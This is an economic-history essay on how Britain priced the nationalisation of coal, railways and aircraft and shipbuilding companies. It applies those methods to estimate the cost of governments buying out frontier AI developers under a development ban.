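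Compensation went to colliery companies, not directly to their shareholders, as the chancellor Stafford Cripps explained in Hansard (1949). The directors who had run the mines therefore pursued the claims and received the money for the companies. The mines passed to the Coal Board free of mortgages, so lenders lost their security over them but gained a claim on the compensation. If creditors were pursuing a company because of nationalisation, it could ask a special tribunal for protection until its money arrived.

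### What the published totals include

Official answers give several totals for coal compensation, and they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| £164.66 million | The tribunal's award for pits, machinery and other assets with coal industry value |
| £242 million | The part of the former owners' compensation paid in Treasury stock; they also received £67 million in cash |
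| £292 million | The Coal Board's debt to the government for compensation, without the £18 million of refunds for investment |
| £388 million | The £292 million and the refunds, plus £78.4 million of Treasury stock exchanged for Coal Commission stock |

The £242 million comes from a district-by-district account in Hansard, which gives a total of £309.7 million in stock and cash. Yorkshire received £66.9 million of this and Bristol less than £32,000. Another answer in Hansard gives the £292 million and the two items it leaves out. The three add up to the £388 million given in Hansard (1973) as the compensation paid. But the £78.4 million was not part of the price of the colliery companies, because the Coal Commission, which had taken over the right to charge royalties on coal under a 1938 law, was a public body.

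Their former owners received about £310 million, nearly twice the tribunal's award. Interest was extra. Geoffrey Lloyd, the minister at the time, said that the yearly payments contained none (Hansard, 1954). A global sum limits a government's spending only on the assets it covers, and in coal it covered little more than half of the final bill.

### Did compensation end the opposition?

The Conservatives opposed the bill from the start. When Shinwell claimed that both their leader, Winston Churchill, and the Mining Association had accepted the principle of nationalisation, MPs shouted "No". Eden called the global sum arbitrary and warned that a country with so much property abroad should be careful about the precedents it set. When ministers decided to send the bill's detailed work to a committee instead of the full Commons, the Opposition promised to do all it could to stop them, "weak though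 it may be in numbers" (Hansard, 1946).

The Conservatives far outnumbered Labour in the House of Lords and could have delayed the bill there. Lord Swinton, speaking for them in May 1946, said he expected the Lords to accept the bill's structure and try to improve it (Hansard, 1946). He spoke two months before the award, so the amount cannot explain the Conservatives' restraint, though the promise of an impartial tribunal might have contributed to it.

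By 1949 Conservative speakers were complaining mainly about delay. Brendan Bracken, who spoke for the party on coal, called the extension of interim payments "petty and tardy justice". The Conservatives' silence about the total is weak evidence that they were satisfied with it, because the Speaker had ruled it out of order. Better evidence is that Bracken had urged ministers to use the coal method in other industries, according to Robens, and called payment at stock market prices "a gross swindle". The owners themselves may have been less content than these politicians.

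Most criticism of the amount came from the other side. Blyton thought the government had paid too much and said compensation had caused great bitterness among the miners. Willie Gallacher, a Communist MP, believed the owners were better off than if they had kept their "semi-bankrupt industry". The Coal Board had to repay the government for the compensation, so in 1954 Labour MPs were still blaming the compensation for the Board's losses. By then the Conservatives had been back in office for more than two years. They kept the Coal Board and went on paying, although they returned most of the steel industry to private owners.

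Compensation explains only part of this. Labour had won a landslide in 1945, and a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, treated the bill's Commons majority as certain. The owners' chance of winning, p in the formula for the indifference payment, was close to zero. A firm in that position should settle for whatever the law would give it anyway, minus the cost of fighting. The coal settlement therefore provides little evidence of how much an AI developer with a serious chance of defeating a ban in court would have to be paid to consent.

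Defeating the bill would also not have given the owners back the industry they had run before the war. In 1943 Churchill had promised that wartime control would continue until Parliament decided the industry's future, as Gaitskell reminded MPs (Hansard, *Coal Industry Nationalisation Bill*). The industry was shrinking too, with working pits falling from 2,718 in 1924 to 1,634 in 1945 and yearly output from 267 million tons to 174 million. The government set aside up to £150 million for investment in the first five years, almost as much as the tribunal awarded for the existing pits. Few AI investors would consider their industry's prospects so poor.

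The owners also needed miners, who had wanted nationalisation for decades and were leaving the pits. A Liberal speaker in the January debate said that at least a third of them would leave if the government lifted the wartime order that kept them there. An owner who kept a mine might not have found enough people to work it. The same problem probably also discouraged the Conservatives from returning the mines to private owners in the 1950s, whatever they thought of the compensation.

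Compensation made more difference to how the owners behaved before and after the takeover. They could not stop the bill, but they could have let the mines run down during the 17 months between the election and the takeover, when the country was badly short of coal. The refunds gave them a reason to keep investing even if they opposed nationalisation, and the interim payments helped companies meet their costs while they waited.

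Labour did not use this method again. For the railways, it based compensation on stock market prices. Robens said in 1949 that the delays had proved the government right to choose a different basis for later industries.

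## British railways: the stock market price paid in guaranteed bonds

On 18 November 1946 the transport minister, Alfred Barnes, told the Commons what the government would pay for Britain's railways, more than a year before it took them over. Ministers used the market prices of railway securities on the London Stock Exchange instead of appointing a tribunal, as they had for coal.

Owners would receive each security's average quoted price over six days earlier that November, the 1st and the 4th to the 8th, according to Hansard (1946). If the average from before Labour's election victory in July 1945 was higher, they would receive that instead. The pre-election average used one mid-month quotation for each month from February to July 1945. The six days had already passed when Barnes spoke, so nobody could buy railway stock to push up the price the government would pay.

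### Why there were two dates

A share price is a poor guide to a company's value if investors expect the government to take it cheaply. Suppose a railway share would be worth V if the company stayed private, investors see a chance q of nationalisation, and they expect compensation of C. They will pay about

price = (1 − q)V + qC

If a share's value without nationalisation, V, is £100 and investors fear they will get only £60 if it is nationalised, the share trades at £96 when the chance of nationalisation is 10% and at £64 when it is 90%. A government that waits until the chance is 90% and then pays the market price pays £36 less than V because of the fear it has caused.

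The problem disappears if investors expect to receive the market price itself, because C then equals the price and the formula gives a price of V for any q below 100%. But once nationalisation is certain, V drops out and the price depends only on what investors expect to receive. Railway stocks were close to that position by November 1946. Nigel Birch, a Conservative MP, said in a 1947 debate recorded in Hansard that only the likely compensation affects a share's price after a government has decided to nationalise.

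Ministers included the pre-election average to correct for this. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, told MPs in December 1946 that they had first considered using only this average, because few people before the election had expected Labour to win and take the railways (Hansard (1946)). Prices then rose as the government pushed interest rates down. Ministers added the November dates so that holders would share in the rise, and for most securities the November price was higher.

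That doesn't prove that fear had no effect on the price. Birch pointed out that Consols, government bonds with no repayment date, had risen from 83 to 95 since the government announced nationalisation, while railway prices had stayed where they were. A railway stock could be worth more than in 1945 but less than it would have been without the threat. The earlier date was imperfect too. Another Conservative, Hugh Molson, recalled that railway stocks had fallen in December 1944, two months before the pre-election average began, when Labour's conference voted for nationalisation against its leaders' wishes. Dalton couldn't remember the vote but promised to look it up, and the government was still defending the same dates in 1947.

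### How a holder's shares became transport stock

On 1 January 1948 most holders of railway securities became, by law, holders of British Transport 3 per cent Stock 1978–88. The British Transport Commission, the public body that now owned the railways, issued this stock, and the government guaranteed it. The stock paid 3% a year, and the Commission could repay its face value from July 1978 and had to do so by July 1988. The Treasury minute in Hansard (1948) declared that stock with a face value of £100 was worth £100 on the day of issue.

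The London Midland and Scottish Railway (LMS), one of the four main companies, had issued several kinds of security. Its debentures were loans on which it paid fixed interest. Its preference stock carried a fixed dividend, which it paid before ordinary shareholders got anything. The table uses the prices announced in 1946 to convert a holding with a £1,000 face value.

| £1,000 of LMS stock | Transport stock received (£) | New yearly income (£) | Earlier yearly income (£) |
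|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% debenture | 1,186.88 | 35.61 | 40 |
| 4% preference | 854.38 | 25.63 | 40 |
| Ordinary | 295.00 | 8.85 | 0 in 1938 |

The preference stock had a price of £85 8s 9d, or about £85.44, per £100 of face value. A holder of £1,000 therefore received about £854 in transport stock, which paid 3%, or £25.63 a year. That was 36% less than the £40 a year the holder had received before. A debenture holder lost only 11%, because investors had considered debentures safer and had been paying more for the same £40 a year.

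Sir John Mellor, a Conservative MP, asked how the Treasury had worked out that the new stock was worth its face value. Stafford Cripps, who had replaced Dalton as chancellor, said the Treasury had not fixed the terms by "arithmetical calculations" (Hansard, 1948). Mellor also suggested that investors normally pay less for stock the government only guarantees than for the government's own bonds (Hansard, 1948). If he was right, holders may have received slightly less than the law promised. But the Act relied on the Treasury's opinion, and Cripps declined to add to his earlier answer.

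The Commission issued £927,313,593 of the stock for the railways, not counting London Transport (Hansard (1966)).

### The owners' complaint

The first reactions were mild. Dalton quoted the *Daily Telegraph*, which had called the method fair, and the *Financial Times*, which had noted that investors would do no worse than if they had sold at current prices. Opposition grew as holders worked out their future income. Sir Waldron Smithers, a Conservative MP, put the interest on the new stock at £25.48 million a year, against £43 million under the wartime control agreement (Hansard (1946)). Both figures included London Transport. For the four main companies alone, W. S. Morrison, another Conservative, calculated a 45% fall, from £41.5 million to £22.7 million.

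Both calculations assumed that the new stock would pay 2½%, as did the government's own estimates at the time. By January 1948 the Treasury thought a stock had to pay 3% to be worth its face value. The holders' compensation stayed the same in pounds, but it earned a fifth more interest than MPs had expected, which reduced the four companies' loss of income from 45% to about a third.

If interest rates had instead fallen before the issue, holders would have earned less interest on each pound of compensation. This was the practical point of Birch's complaint about Consols. £950 would buy £1,145 of them at a price of 83, but only £1,000 at 95, so the yearly interest would drop from about £28.60 to £25.

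Morrison objected to the method as well as to the loss of income. The state was both buyer and valuer, and it allowed the railways no arbitration. The prices came from small sales, often forced by a death or a need for cash, whereas anyone trying to buy a whole company would have driven the price up. He cited the aircraft maker Short Brothers, which the government took over during the war. The Treasury offered the stock market price of 29s 3d a share, but an arbitrator who valued the company as a whole awarded 41s 9d, 43% more.

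Stock market pricing could also discourage investment. A company that reinvests its profits pays smaller dividends, and Morrison thought this kept its share price down. Directors in steel and electricity, which Labour planned to take over next, therefore had a reason to pay out cash they should have spent on new equipment. The coal refunds had dealt with a similar problem, but the railway formula had no such refunds.

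Sir Ralph Glyn, an MP and railway director, said no railway stockholder would ever believe the terms were just. The Communist MP Willie Gallacher, who sat on the other side of the House, had already said, "They are getting too much."

### Was the wartime income a fair comparison?

Dalton's main reply was that the railways could not have kept up their wartime income. During the war the government had paid the four companies a fixed rent of £38 million a year and kept the earnings. Carrying troops and munitions had made the railways very profitable, but that traffic was now disappearing. Glenvil Hall, a Treasury minister, said in the 1947 debate that the railways' net revenue had averaged about £36 million a year between the wars and was only £29 million in 1938. The stock issued for the railways paid £27.8 million a year (Hansard (1970)), so it guaranteed the holders nearly as much as the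 railways had earned in the last full year of peace.

Dalton also thought that unrestricted competition from lorries would soon bankrupt the railways. This was one of his reasons for rejecting a tribunal, which would have had to guess how far future governments would protect the railways from road transport before it could estimate their net maintainable revenue. He added that valuing all the stations and track would take years and hordes of technicians. According to a newspaper report, *British Railways*, railway chiefs had hoped for such a valuation and claimed that their assets would cost £2,000 million to replace. But the railways could be worth far less than that if they were losing customers.

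In partial defence of the owners, Ralph Assheton, a Conservative MP, said that the railways' costs had doubled since before the war, while the minister had let fares and charges rise by no more than about a third. So the government was holding down the income of a business it was about to buy. Labour's Ernest Davies doubted that higher charges would have helped much, because customers could move their goods by road.

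Later research mostly supports Dalton. *'A very poor bag of physical assets'* (Crompton 1996), which takes its title from Dalton's speech, examines the claim that the terms amounted to virtual confiscation. It concludes from the industry's longer-term performance that people in 1947 over-estimated the railways' prospects and value. *'An awkward fence to cross'*, a study of the companies between the wars, finds that they had issued too much capital and invested too little of it in physical equipment, and that they probably could not have solved their financial problems under their existing ownership.

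The actual payments are a better comparison than the wartime rent. From 1948 to 1958, the former owners' transport stock earned £308 million in interest. Railway stockholders had received £389 million in interest and dividends from 1929 to 1939, according to Hansard (1960). The new income was thus 21% lower over eleven years. These totals ignore inflation, and £308 million bought far less in the 1950s than in the 1930s. In exchange for the lower income, holders no longer had to worry about bad years, and some had been through many. Dalton said that one class of ordinary stock in the London and North Eastern Railway had paid nothing in twenty years.

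### What inflation and interest rates did to the stock

The transport stock protected its holders from a failing railway but exposed them to inflation and rising interest rates. Their interest would stay at 3% even if prices rose, and if interest rates rose, buyers would pay less for the stock.

In 1968 the stock had 20 years left. If investors could get 7% elsewhere, they would pay a holder about £58 for stock with a face value of £100. If shop prices had doubled since 1948, that £58 would buy only what £29 bought then. The Treasury minister Harold Lever gave a similar figure in March 1968, when he put the purchasing value of £100 of the stock at £30 11s, compared with £100 in 1948 (Hansard (1968)). Lever gave no calculation, but the figure probably reflects both inflation and a fall in the stock's market price. The holder had also collected £3 a year, although each payment bought less than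 the one before.

Holders could avoid these risks because, unlike the coal companies under the original Act, they could sell their stock from the first day. Dalton suggested that older people without dependants could buy an annuity to increase their income. Trustees had less choice, since many could buy only from a legal list of safe investments. The loss therefore fell mainly on people who trusted the government's promise and kept the stock.

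A shorter bond reduces the danger. In the 1968 example, the stock would sell for about £86 if it had only four years left, because the buyer would soon get the full £100 back. Neither kind of bond protects the holder from inflation unless the government links the payments to prices.

A government guarantee can also turn out to cover less than investors thought. The government had guaranteed both interest and repayment on London Transport's 3 per cent stock, but it abolished the board that had issued the stock and exchanged the stock for the new kind. Dalton argued that the old guarantee applied only if the board defaulted, and the board would no longer exist. He also calculated that holders would earn slightly more than before. The Stock Exchange Council still thought the public would see the exchange as the government breaking its word.

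At first the Transport Commission had to pay the interest on the compensation stock from its own revenue. An Act of 1962 made the Treasury responsible for £1,052 million of the stock, including some issued for other assets. All of it was still outstanding in 1975 (Hansard 1975). By then inflation had greatly reduced the real value of the debt, which benefited taxpayers at the holders' expense.

### Coal and the railways compared

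The railway method was far quicker than the one used for coal. Most railway holders got their stock on the day the government took over the companies. *Transport Act 1947 (notice to shareholders)* (1948), a British Transport Commission notice, announced that some others would get theirs in June 1948. The government had taken over the mines a year before the railways, but it issued the coal stock between June 1950 and December 1956.

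Railway owners also had much less to dispute. Compensation was based on published prices, so there was no global sum to divide and no inventory of assets to check. Arbitration was available only for securities that had no quotation on the six days. Most of the argument took place in Parliament before the Act passed. The compensation stock went directly to investors, whereas in coal it went to the companies.

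The choice of date mattered much more for the railways than for coal, where a tribunal set the figure and could ignore a bad week on the stock market. If railway prices on the six days had been 10% lower, and the pre-election average had not made up the difference, holders would have lost about £93 million. But anyone with a newspaper could check the railway prices, while the coal tribunal never explained its figure.

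Railway owners demanded a tribunal like the one for coal, but it might well have given them less. Dalton calculated that the £908 million price for the four main companies was 22.7 times a yearly revenue of £40 million, and he thought that revenue was too high to last. The coal owners received roughly twelve times their former profits, but the two businesses carried different risks, so the lower multiple doesn't show that coal owners got a worse deal. Birch conceded that a tribunal might award railway stockholders less but argued that they were entitled to an independent decision anyway.

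### Companies that had no share price

In 1977 a Labour government nationalised most of Britain's aircraft and shipbuilding industries, again using stock market prices to set compensation. For companies without listed shares, which included most of those in the dispute that followed, the law based compensation on what the shares would have been worth if they had been listed. A government would need the same kind of estimate for an AI developer that is still privately held. The European Court of Human Rights' *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986) gives the details.

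The relevant price was the average over the six months ending on 28 February 1974, the day of the election that brought Labour to power. The government wanted to use prices from before the prospect of nationalisation had distorted them. But it took over the aircraft companies only in April 1977 and the shipbuilders that July, and it made no adjustment for growth or inflation in the meantime.

To value most profitable companies, the government's accountants started with the after-tax earnings an investor would have looked at in early 1974. They multiplied these by the ratio of share price to earnings at similar listed companies. If a company made up a large part of a listed group, they started from the parent's share price instead. For companies that made no profit, they usually estimated what the assets would have sold for.

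The main dispute over British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) was about which earnings to use in valuing it. The government began with BAC's 1972 after-tax earnings of £3.3 million, and its accountants suggested a value of £31 million to £35 million, about ten times as much. But BAC's pre-tax profits doubled in 1973 and reached £53.6 million in 1977. The owners' representative first argued that BAC should be valued at the date of the takeover, and later that investors in early 1974 could have foreseen much of this growth. The government accepted that 1973 earnings could count. Its offer rose from £51 million in November 1978 to £95 million in August 1980, when the owners settled.

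| Company | Government accountants' valuation (£m) | Owners' estimate at the takeover (£m) | Settlement (£m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BAC | 31–35 | 275 or more | 95 |
| Vosper Thornycroft | 4.2–4.6 | 37.7 | 5.3 |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | 2.8–3.2 | 16 | 6 |
| Kincaid | 3.0–3.3 | 18 or more | 3.8 |
| Hall Russell | 0.9–1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The owners had an interest in high estimates, and they used different methods. Kincaid's, for instance, is an estimate of its assets. Still, Vosper Thornycroft made £5.5 million before tax in 1976 alone, more than its owner received for the whole business. The owners also got nothing extra for giving up control, although BAC's former owners thought a buyer would have paid at least 30% more for control.

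The government argued that it deserved any growth after February 1974 because it also bore the risk of decline. But ministers limited that risk when one shipbuilder, Drypool, became insolvent. They removed it from the bill so that they would not have to pay its shareholders the old price. Other owners could not withdraw when their companies did unexpectedly well.

The law also stopped owners from stripping a company of its assets before the takeover. BAC had paid a special dividend of £15 million in February 1974, and the government deducted £19.7 million from the compensation for this and other dividends.

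The railway method lost most of its speed when a company had no real share price. Owners of the listed shares received their compensation on the day of the takeover. The owners of BAC, Vosper Thornycroft and Hall Russell received part of theirs earlier but waited more than three years for the final payment. They were paid in short-term bonds, which fell due in 1981 or 1983 and yielded about 10% or 11% a year, so they bore far less inflation risk than railway holders had.

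The Conservatives won the 1979 election while many of these negotiations were still going on. The new ministers called the terms "grossly unfair" to some companies but refused to change them, because many people had already sold shares on the basis of those terms. They did raise their offers slightly within the existing formula.

Several former owners took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. They accepted the nationalisation but argued that the compensation was so low that it violated their right to property. They also complained of discrimination and of too little access to a court. On 8 July 1986 the court found no violation on any of these grounds. It gave governments wide latitude to decide how to compensate owners and held that they may pay less than full market value when they nationalise an industry. The case summary *Lithgow And Others v The United Kingdom* explains,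 as part of the reasoning, that pricing a whole industry is especially complex and calls for different considerations from the compulsory purchase of land.

Critics still considered the terms unfair after the ruling. In a House of Lords debate that November, one speaker complained that Yarrow's owners had received £6 million for a business later sold for £34 million (Hansard (1986)).

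## What buying out AI developers would cost and how to set the price

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so a government that wanted to copy the railway method could now look up the company's price. The first trade was at $111.50 a share, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By the end of the day the price had fallen to $97.17 and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion.

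Even that figure is open to argument. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a much lower total for almost the same closing price. The higher total implies about 18 billion shares and the lower one about 13.4 billion. The difference is probably shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. A buyer of the whole company would have to pay those people too, so the higher count is a better guide to the cost of a buyout.

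OpenAI has no share price, but on 6 November investors reportedly sent it $11 billion in a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That money bought less than 1% of the company, so the valuation reflects only what a few investors would pay for a small stake. *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion before AI shares fell. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) expects a stock market listing to bring in far less than $1.25 trillion.

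SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, was worth about $1.95 trillion on the day Anthropic listed. That value includes its rocket business and the Starlink satellite internet service. Its AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than Starlink did, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). But part of that revenue came from leasing computers, which SpaceX could continue under a ban on frontier development.

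### Why Google and Meta need a price for a division

Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth $4.54 trillion in early June, more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined, according to the Associated Press's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026). Most of its business would survive a ban on training frontier models, and a government could impose that ban without buying Google's search engine. The same is true of Meta and its social networks.

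Google's AI division has no share price, and its accounts would be easy to dispute. Google has built its Gemini models into search and Maps, so if a better model keeps people using Google search, the gain shows up as advertising revenue. Before a tribunal, Google would credit Gemini with as much of that revenue as it could, while the government would argue that Gemini is an expense.

It would make more sense to base the price on how much less Alphabet would be worth if it could no longer do frontier development. That loss could be well below the value of its AI division. OpenAI's ChatGPT competes with Google search, so a ban that stopped OpenAI from improving it would protect Google's main source of profit. Google would lose more if the joint project licensed better models to everyone, because its own models would no longer give it an advantage. A government therefore has to decide how the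 project will sell its models before it can work out what it owes Google.

### Three ways to set a price

One option is to pay the **market price on a fixed date**. For Anthropic, this is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. For OpenAI, valuers would have to estimate what its shares would fetch if it were listed, as British officials did for aircraft companies in the 1970s. *‘Cleared for Takeoff’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Nvidia. ARD #204* (Parekh, 2026) reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. At its first traded price, Anthropic was worth about 118 times its revenue for that quarter. The same multiple gives $1.18 trillion for OpenAI, close to the figure from its funding round. However, OpenAI's owners would struggle to justify that multiple, because OpenAI made an operating loss of about $11 billion in the quarter,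 while Anthropic lost only about half a billion. Applied to SpaceX's AI business, the multiple gives about $890 billion, which is probably too high, since leasing out computers is usually worth less per dollar of revenue than selling a leading model.

**A tribunal's estimate of future profits.** The coal tribunal could at least look at past profits. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, then reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, much of it from a one-off charge. None of these numbers is a net maintainable revenue. A tribunal would have to predict how large the AI market will be, what share of it Anthropic will win and how much Anthropic will have to spend on computers to keep that share. It would know less about OpenAI, which has not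 had to publish a prospectus. For a division of a larger company, it would also have to decide which revenue to count. SpaceX reports separate figures for its AI business, but its filing does not identify the industries its customers come from, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Some of those customers may be other AI developers that the ban would also hit.

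The government could **refund what investors put in, plus interest**. This needs no forecast and works for both listed and unlisted companies. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion around its flotation (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Parekh puts Amazon's earlier investment at $18 billion and Google's at $33 billion, so the total is at least $170 billion. For SpaceX's AI business, the sum would include the $16.4 billion it spent on equipment in the third quarter alone. The sum is harder to calculate for Google, because its computers run both search and Gemini.

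Refunds are difficult because shareholders bought at very different prices. If the government divided $170 billion equally among 18 billion shares, each would get about $9.50, and someone who had paid $83 in November would lose almost 90%. If it instead repaid what each investor had spent, Amazon would receive little more than $18 billion for a stake worth over $250 billion. Early employees who were paid in shares might get almost nothing, even though the project would need their cooperation most.

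The three methods give similar answers for a company with steady profits. For example, if an established company earns about $20 billion a year, and investors pay ten times that, its price is $200 billion. A tribunal might expect profits of $18 billion a year and award $180 billion. A refund would be the $170 billion the owners put in, because they have already received their return as dividends.

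An imaginary frontier developer will make no profit for five years. Investors see a 50% chance that it will then earn $400 billion a year and a 50% chance that it will earn nothing. On average they expect $200 billion a year, which is worth $2,000 billion at ten times annual profit. Because they must wait five years and want a return of 10% a year, they pay about $1,240 billion today. A tribunal that does the same calculation but puts the chance of success at 20% awards about $500 billion. If investors were instead refunded the $120 billion they put in three years ago, plus 10% a year, they would get about $160 billion.

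| Method | Established company ($ billion) | Frontier developer ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Market price | 200 | 1,240 |
| Tribunal | 180 | 500 |
| Money invested plus a return | 170 | 160 |

The highest price for the established company is less than a fifth above the lowest, but for the frontier developer the highest price is nearly eight times the lowest. Most of the gap between the developer's prices comes from a probability that nobody can check. Each percentage point the owners could add to the tribunal's estimate of that probability would be worth about $25 billion to them, so they would spend heavily on expert witnesses.

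### How an announcement moves the price

Using the market price avoids that argument, but a government's intention to ban frontier development affects that price. The railway section showed how fear of a cheap takeover lowers a share price. With AI companies, the effect could be much larger and can go in either direction.

Suppose a developer is worth $2,000 billion if it can carry on and $600 billion if it can't. News leaks that governments are discussing a joint project, and investors put the chance of a ban at 50%. If they expect no compensation, the company's value falls to $1,300 billion. If they expect a buyout at $2,500 billion, it rises to $2,250 billion. A government that then promised to pay the market price would pay either $1,300 billion or $2,250 billion for the same business, depending on what compensation investors had expected. Once a buyout is certain, nothing fixes the price,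 because the market price depends on what investors expect the government to pay, and the government has promised to pay the market price.

The usual solution is to choose a date before the leak. But proposals for an AI monopoly have been public since 2023, so no recent date predates the idea. Prices in November 2026 already reflected some political risk. Bomey (2026) mentions in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that voters had just backed local bans on new data centres.

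An old valuation date also quickly becomes unfair when companies grow this fast. Shortly before its flotation, Anthropic's most recent valuation was $965 billion, less than half its value at the first trade. Its owners would make the same complaint as the owners of British Aircraft Corporation, with far more money at stake.

A government could take an older price and adjust it for how the whole stock market has moved since. Owners would then share in a general rise or fall, while the threat of a ban would have little effect on their compensation. But the adjustment would miss a fall specific to AI, such as the one in autumn 2026. From 6 October to 20 November, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 11.6%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9%, and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 47.5%.

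Nvidia had problems of its own, so its fall overstates what happened to AI companies in general. But a $2 trillion developer whose shares had only followed the Nasdaq would still have cost about $360 billion less at the end of those six weeks, with the same engineers, models and computers.

Anthropic's share price moved even faster. It closed at $88.91 on its second day, 20% below the first trade. Pejic puts it at about $82 a few days later and above $110 on 1 December. With 18 billion shares, the rise from $82 to $110 added about $500 billion to the cost of a buyout in a week, roughly three times the $170 billion that investors had put into the company. One cause was Anthropic's addition to a widely followed share index, which obliges some funds to buy the stock and has little to do with what the company will earn.

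Averaging the share price over six months would keep hundreds of billions of dollars from depending on one bad week, and it would make the price harder for traders to manipulate. The railway formula used a six-day average, and the British law of 1977 used a six-month one. But Anthropic won't have a six-month price history until May 2027.

### The total bill

The next table applies the three methods to the five American businesses that a ban would be most likely to exclude. Much of it is guesswork. The market figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are those given above, and SpaceX's uses Anthropic's multiple. Google's is $2 trillion because Alphabet gained about $2.2 trillion in value in the year to June 2026, a rise that the Associated Press links to Alphabet's spending on AI. This is a high estimate, since some of the gain must belong to advertising and cloud computing. Meta's figure is a guess.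 The tribunal column takes 40% of the market price, as in the imaginary example. The last column adds a return to the known investments and uses rough guesses where companies don't report spending on frontier AI separately.

| Business | Market price ($ billion) | Cautious tribunal ($ billion) | Money invested plus a return ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 800 | 200 |
| OpenAI | 1,250 | 500 | 200 |
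| SpaceX's AI business | 900 | 350 | 100 |
| Google's frontier AI | 2,000 | 800 | 150 |
| Meta's frontier AI | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 6,650 | 2,650 | 750 |

A reasonable range is therefore $0.75 trillion to $6.7 trillion. This excludes smaller developers and all developers outside the United States. The cost would be lower if the project hired one of the five firms instead of excluding it, or if some firms doubted that they could defeat the ban and settled for their indifference payment. A buyer would also recover some of the money, because Anthropic can't yet have spent most of what it raised in November.

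The buyer might also take on the company's spending commitments, on top of the purchase price. According to Deutscher, OpenAI had promised to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres.

American output is roughly $32 trillion a year and the federal debt about $40 trillion. If the United States paid alone, the market price total would equal about 21% of a year's output and add about 17% to the debt. The tribunal total would come to 8% of output and the refund to just over 2%.

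After the Second World War, Britain paid coal and railway owners about £1.24 billion, roughly a tenth of its 1948 national income of around £12 billion. All of Labour's nationalisations from 1946 to 1951, including electricity, gas and steel, cost about £2.6 billion, a little over a fifth of that income. Buying out the AI developers at market prices would burden the United States about as heavily as the whole programme burdened Britain, which a rich country can afford if it badly wants the result.

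Governments would probably pay in bonds, as Britain did. At 5%, the yearly interest would be about $330 billion on the market price total, $130 billion on the tribunal's total and $38 billion on the refund. The federal government already spends about $1 trillion a year on interest.

The British coal and transport boards were supposed to pay the interest from their earnings. A joint project might try the same, but Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in only about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate, and spending more than that. Pejic says both were growing by roughly 50% a quarter. If that continued for another year, their combined revenue would reach about $550 billion a year, which is more than the $330 billion of interest on the total at market prices. But the project could afford the interest only if costs grew much more slowly than revenue. It would be making the same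 bet on future profits as the shareholders it had bought out, and unlike them, it might have to slow down for safety.

### Dividing the cost among member states

All five businesses are American, and so are many of their shareholders. Other countries would therefore be hard to persuade to share the cost in proportion to national output, which is the obvious method. Suppose the United States accounts for 55% of the members' combined output and the bill is $2,650 billion. Americans would pay about $1,460 billion and the other members $1,190 billion. The Netherlands, with an economy of roughly $1.3 trillion, would owe about $60 billion, most of which would go to American investors. The US Treasury would then recover part of the American contribution by taxing some of those investors' gains, revenue the Dutch government would not receive.

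The United States could instead buy out its own companies and count the cost as its contribution to the project. Other members would pay for computers, electricity and staff. Dutch or Japanese voters would more readily pay for something they could see and partly own. The United States would expect a large share of control in return, but some of its allies joined the discussion specifically to avoid giving it that much control.

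Members could also pay in proportion to their share of the project's future profits. This is fair if there are profits, but a finance minister who doubts there will be any would try to take a small share. Whichever rule they choose, each country should probably issue its own bonds. If the members guaranteed the debt jointly and one left, the rest would have to cover its part, and former owners would worry that they might not be paid whenever the members quarrelled.

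### Buying less than the whole company

A government could buy only the frontier business and leave the company with its existing models and customers. In the earlier example, the developer was worth $2,000 billion with frontier development and $600 billion without it, so buying only the frontier business would save $600 billion compared with buying the whole company. The joint project would get the training methods, the unfinished models and any research staff who agreed to come, without having to run a sales department.

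The $600 billion is hard to estimate because no frontier developer has traded as a company that can't build a successor to its current model. A developer's owners would say that what remains will be nearly worthless once the project releases a better model. If the government bought the frontier business on that basis and then kept the project's models off the market for safety reasons, the old products would have no better competitor, and the owners would have been paid for a loss they never suffered. The sale contract could require them to return part of the money in that case.

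Buying chips would cost even less. Chips have a market price, and the project needs many of them. Removing them from private owners would also make the ban harder to break. The sale would give data-centre owners cash, which they could use to repay their lenders. But it would do little for the shareholders of a developer that rents its computers, since most of what they lose is future profit.

Governments could get a similar result by taking over contracts. If the project took over OpenAI's $665 billion of commitments, it would gain computing power that it might have had to order anyway, and suppliers would keep their sales. The project should first check that it needs what OpenAI ordered. It would also need the right to refuse unnecessary contracts, as the Coal Board had.

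Countries can control AI chips without buying them. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement under which countries would gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips but might not be able to use them for the most profitable work. If they deserve payment for this restriction, the amount could be much less than the chips would sell for.

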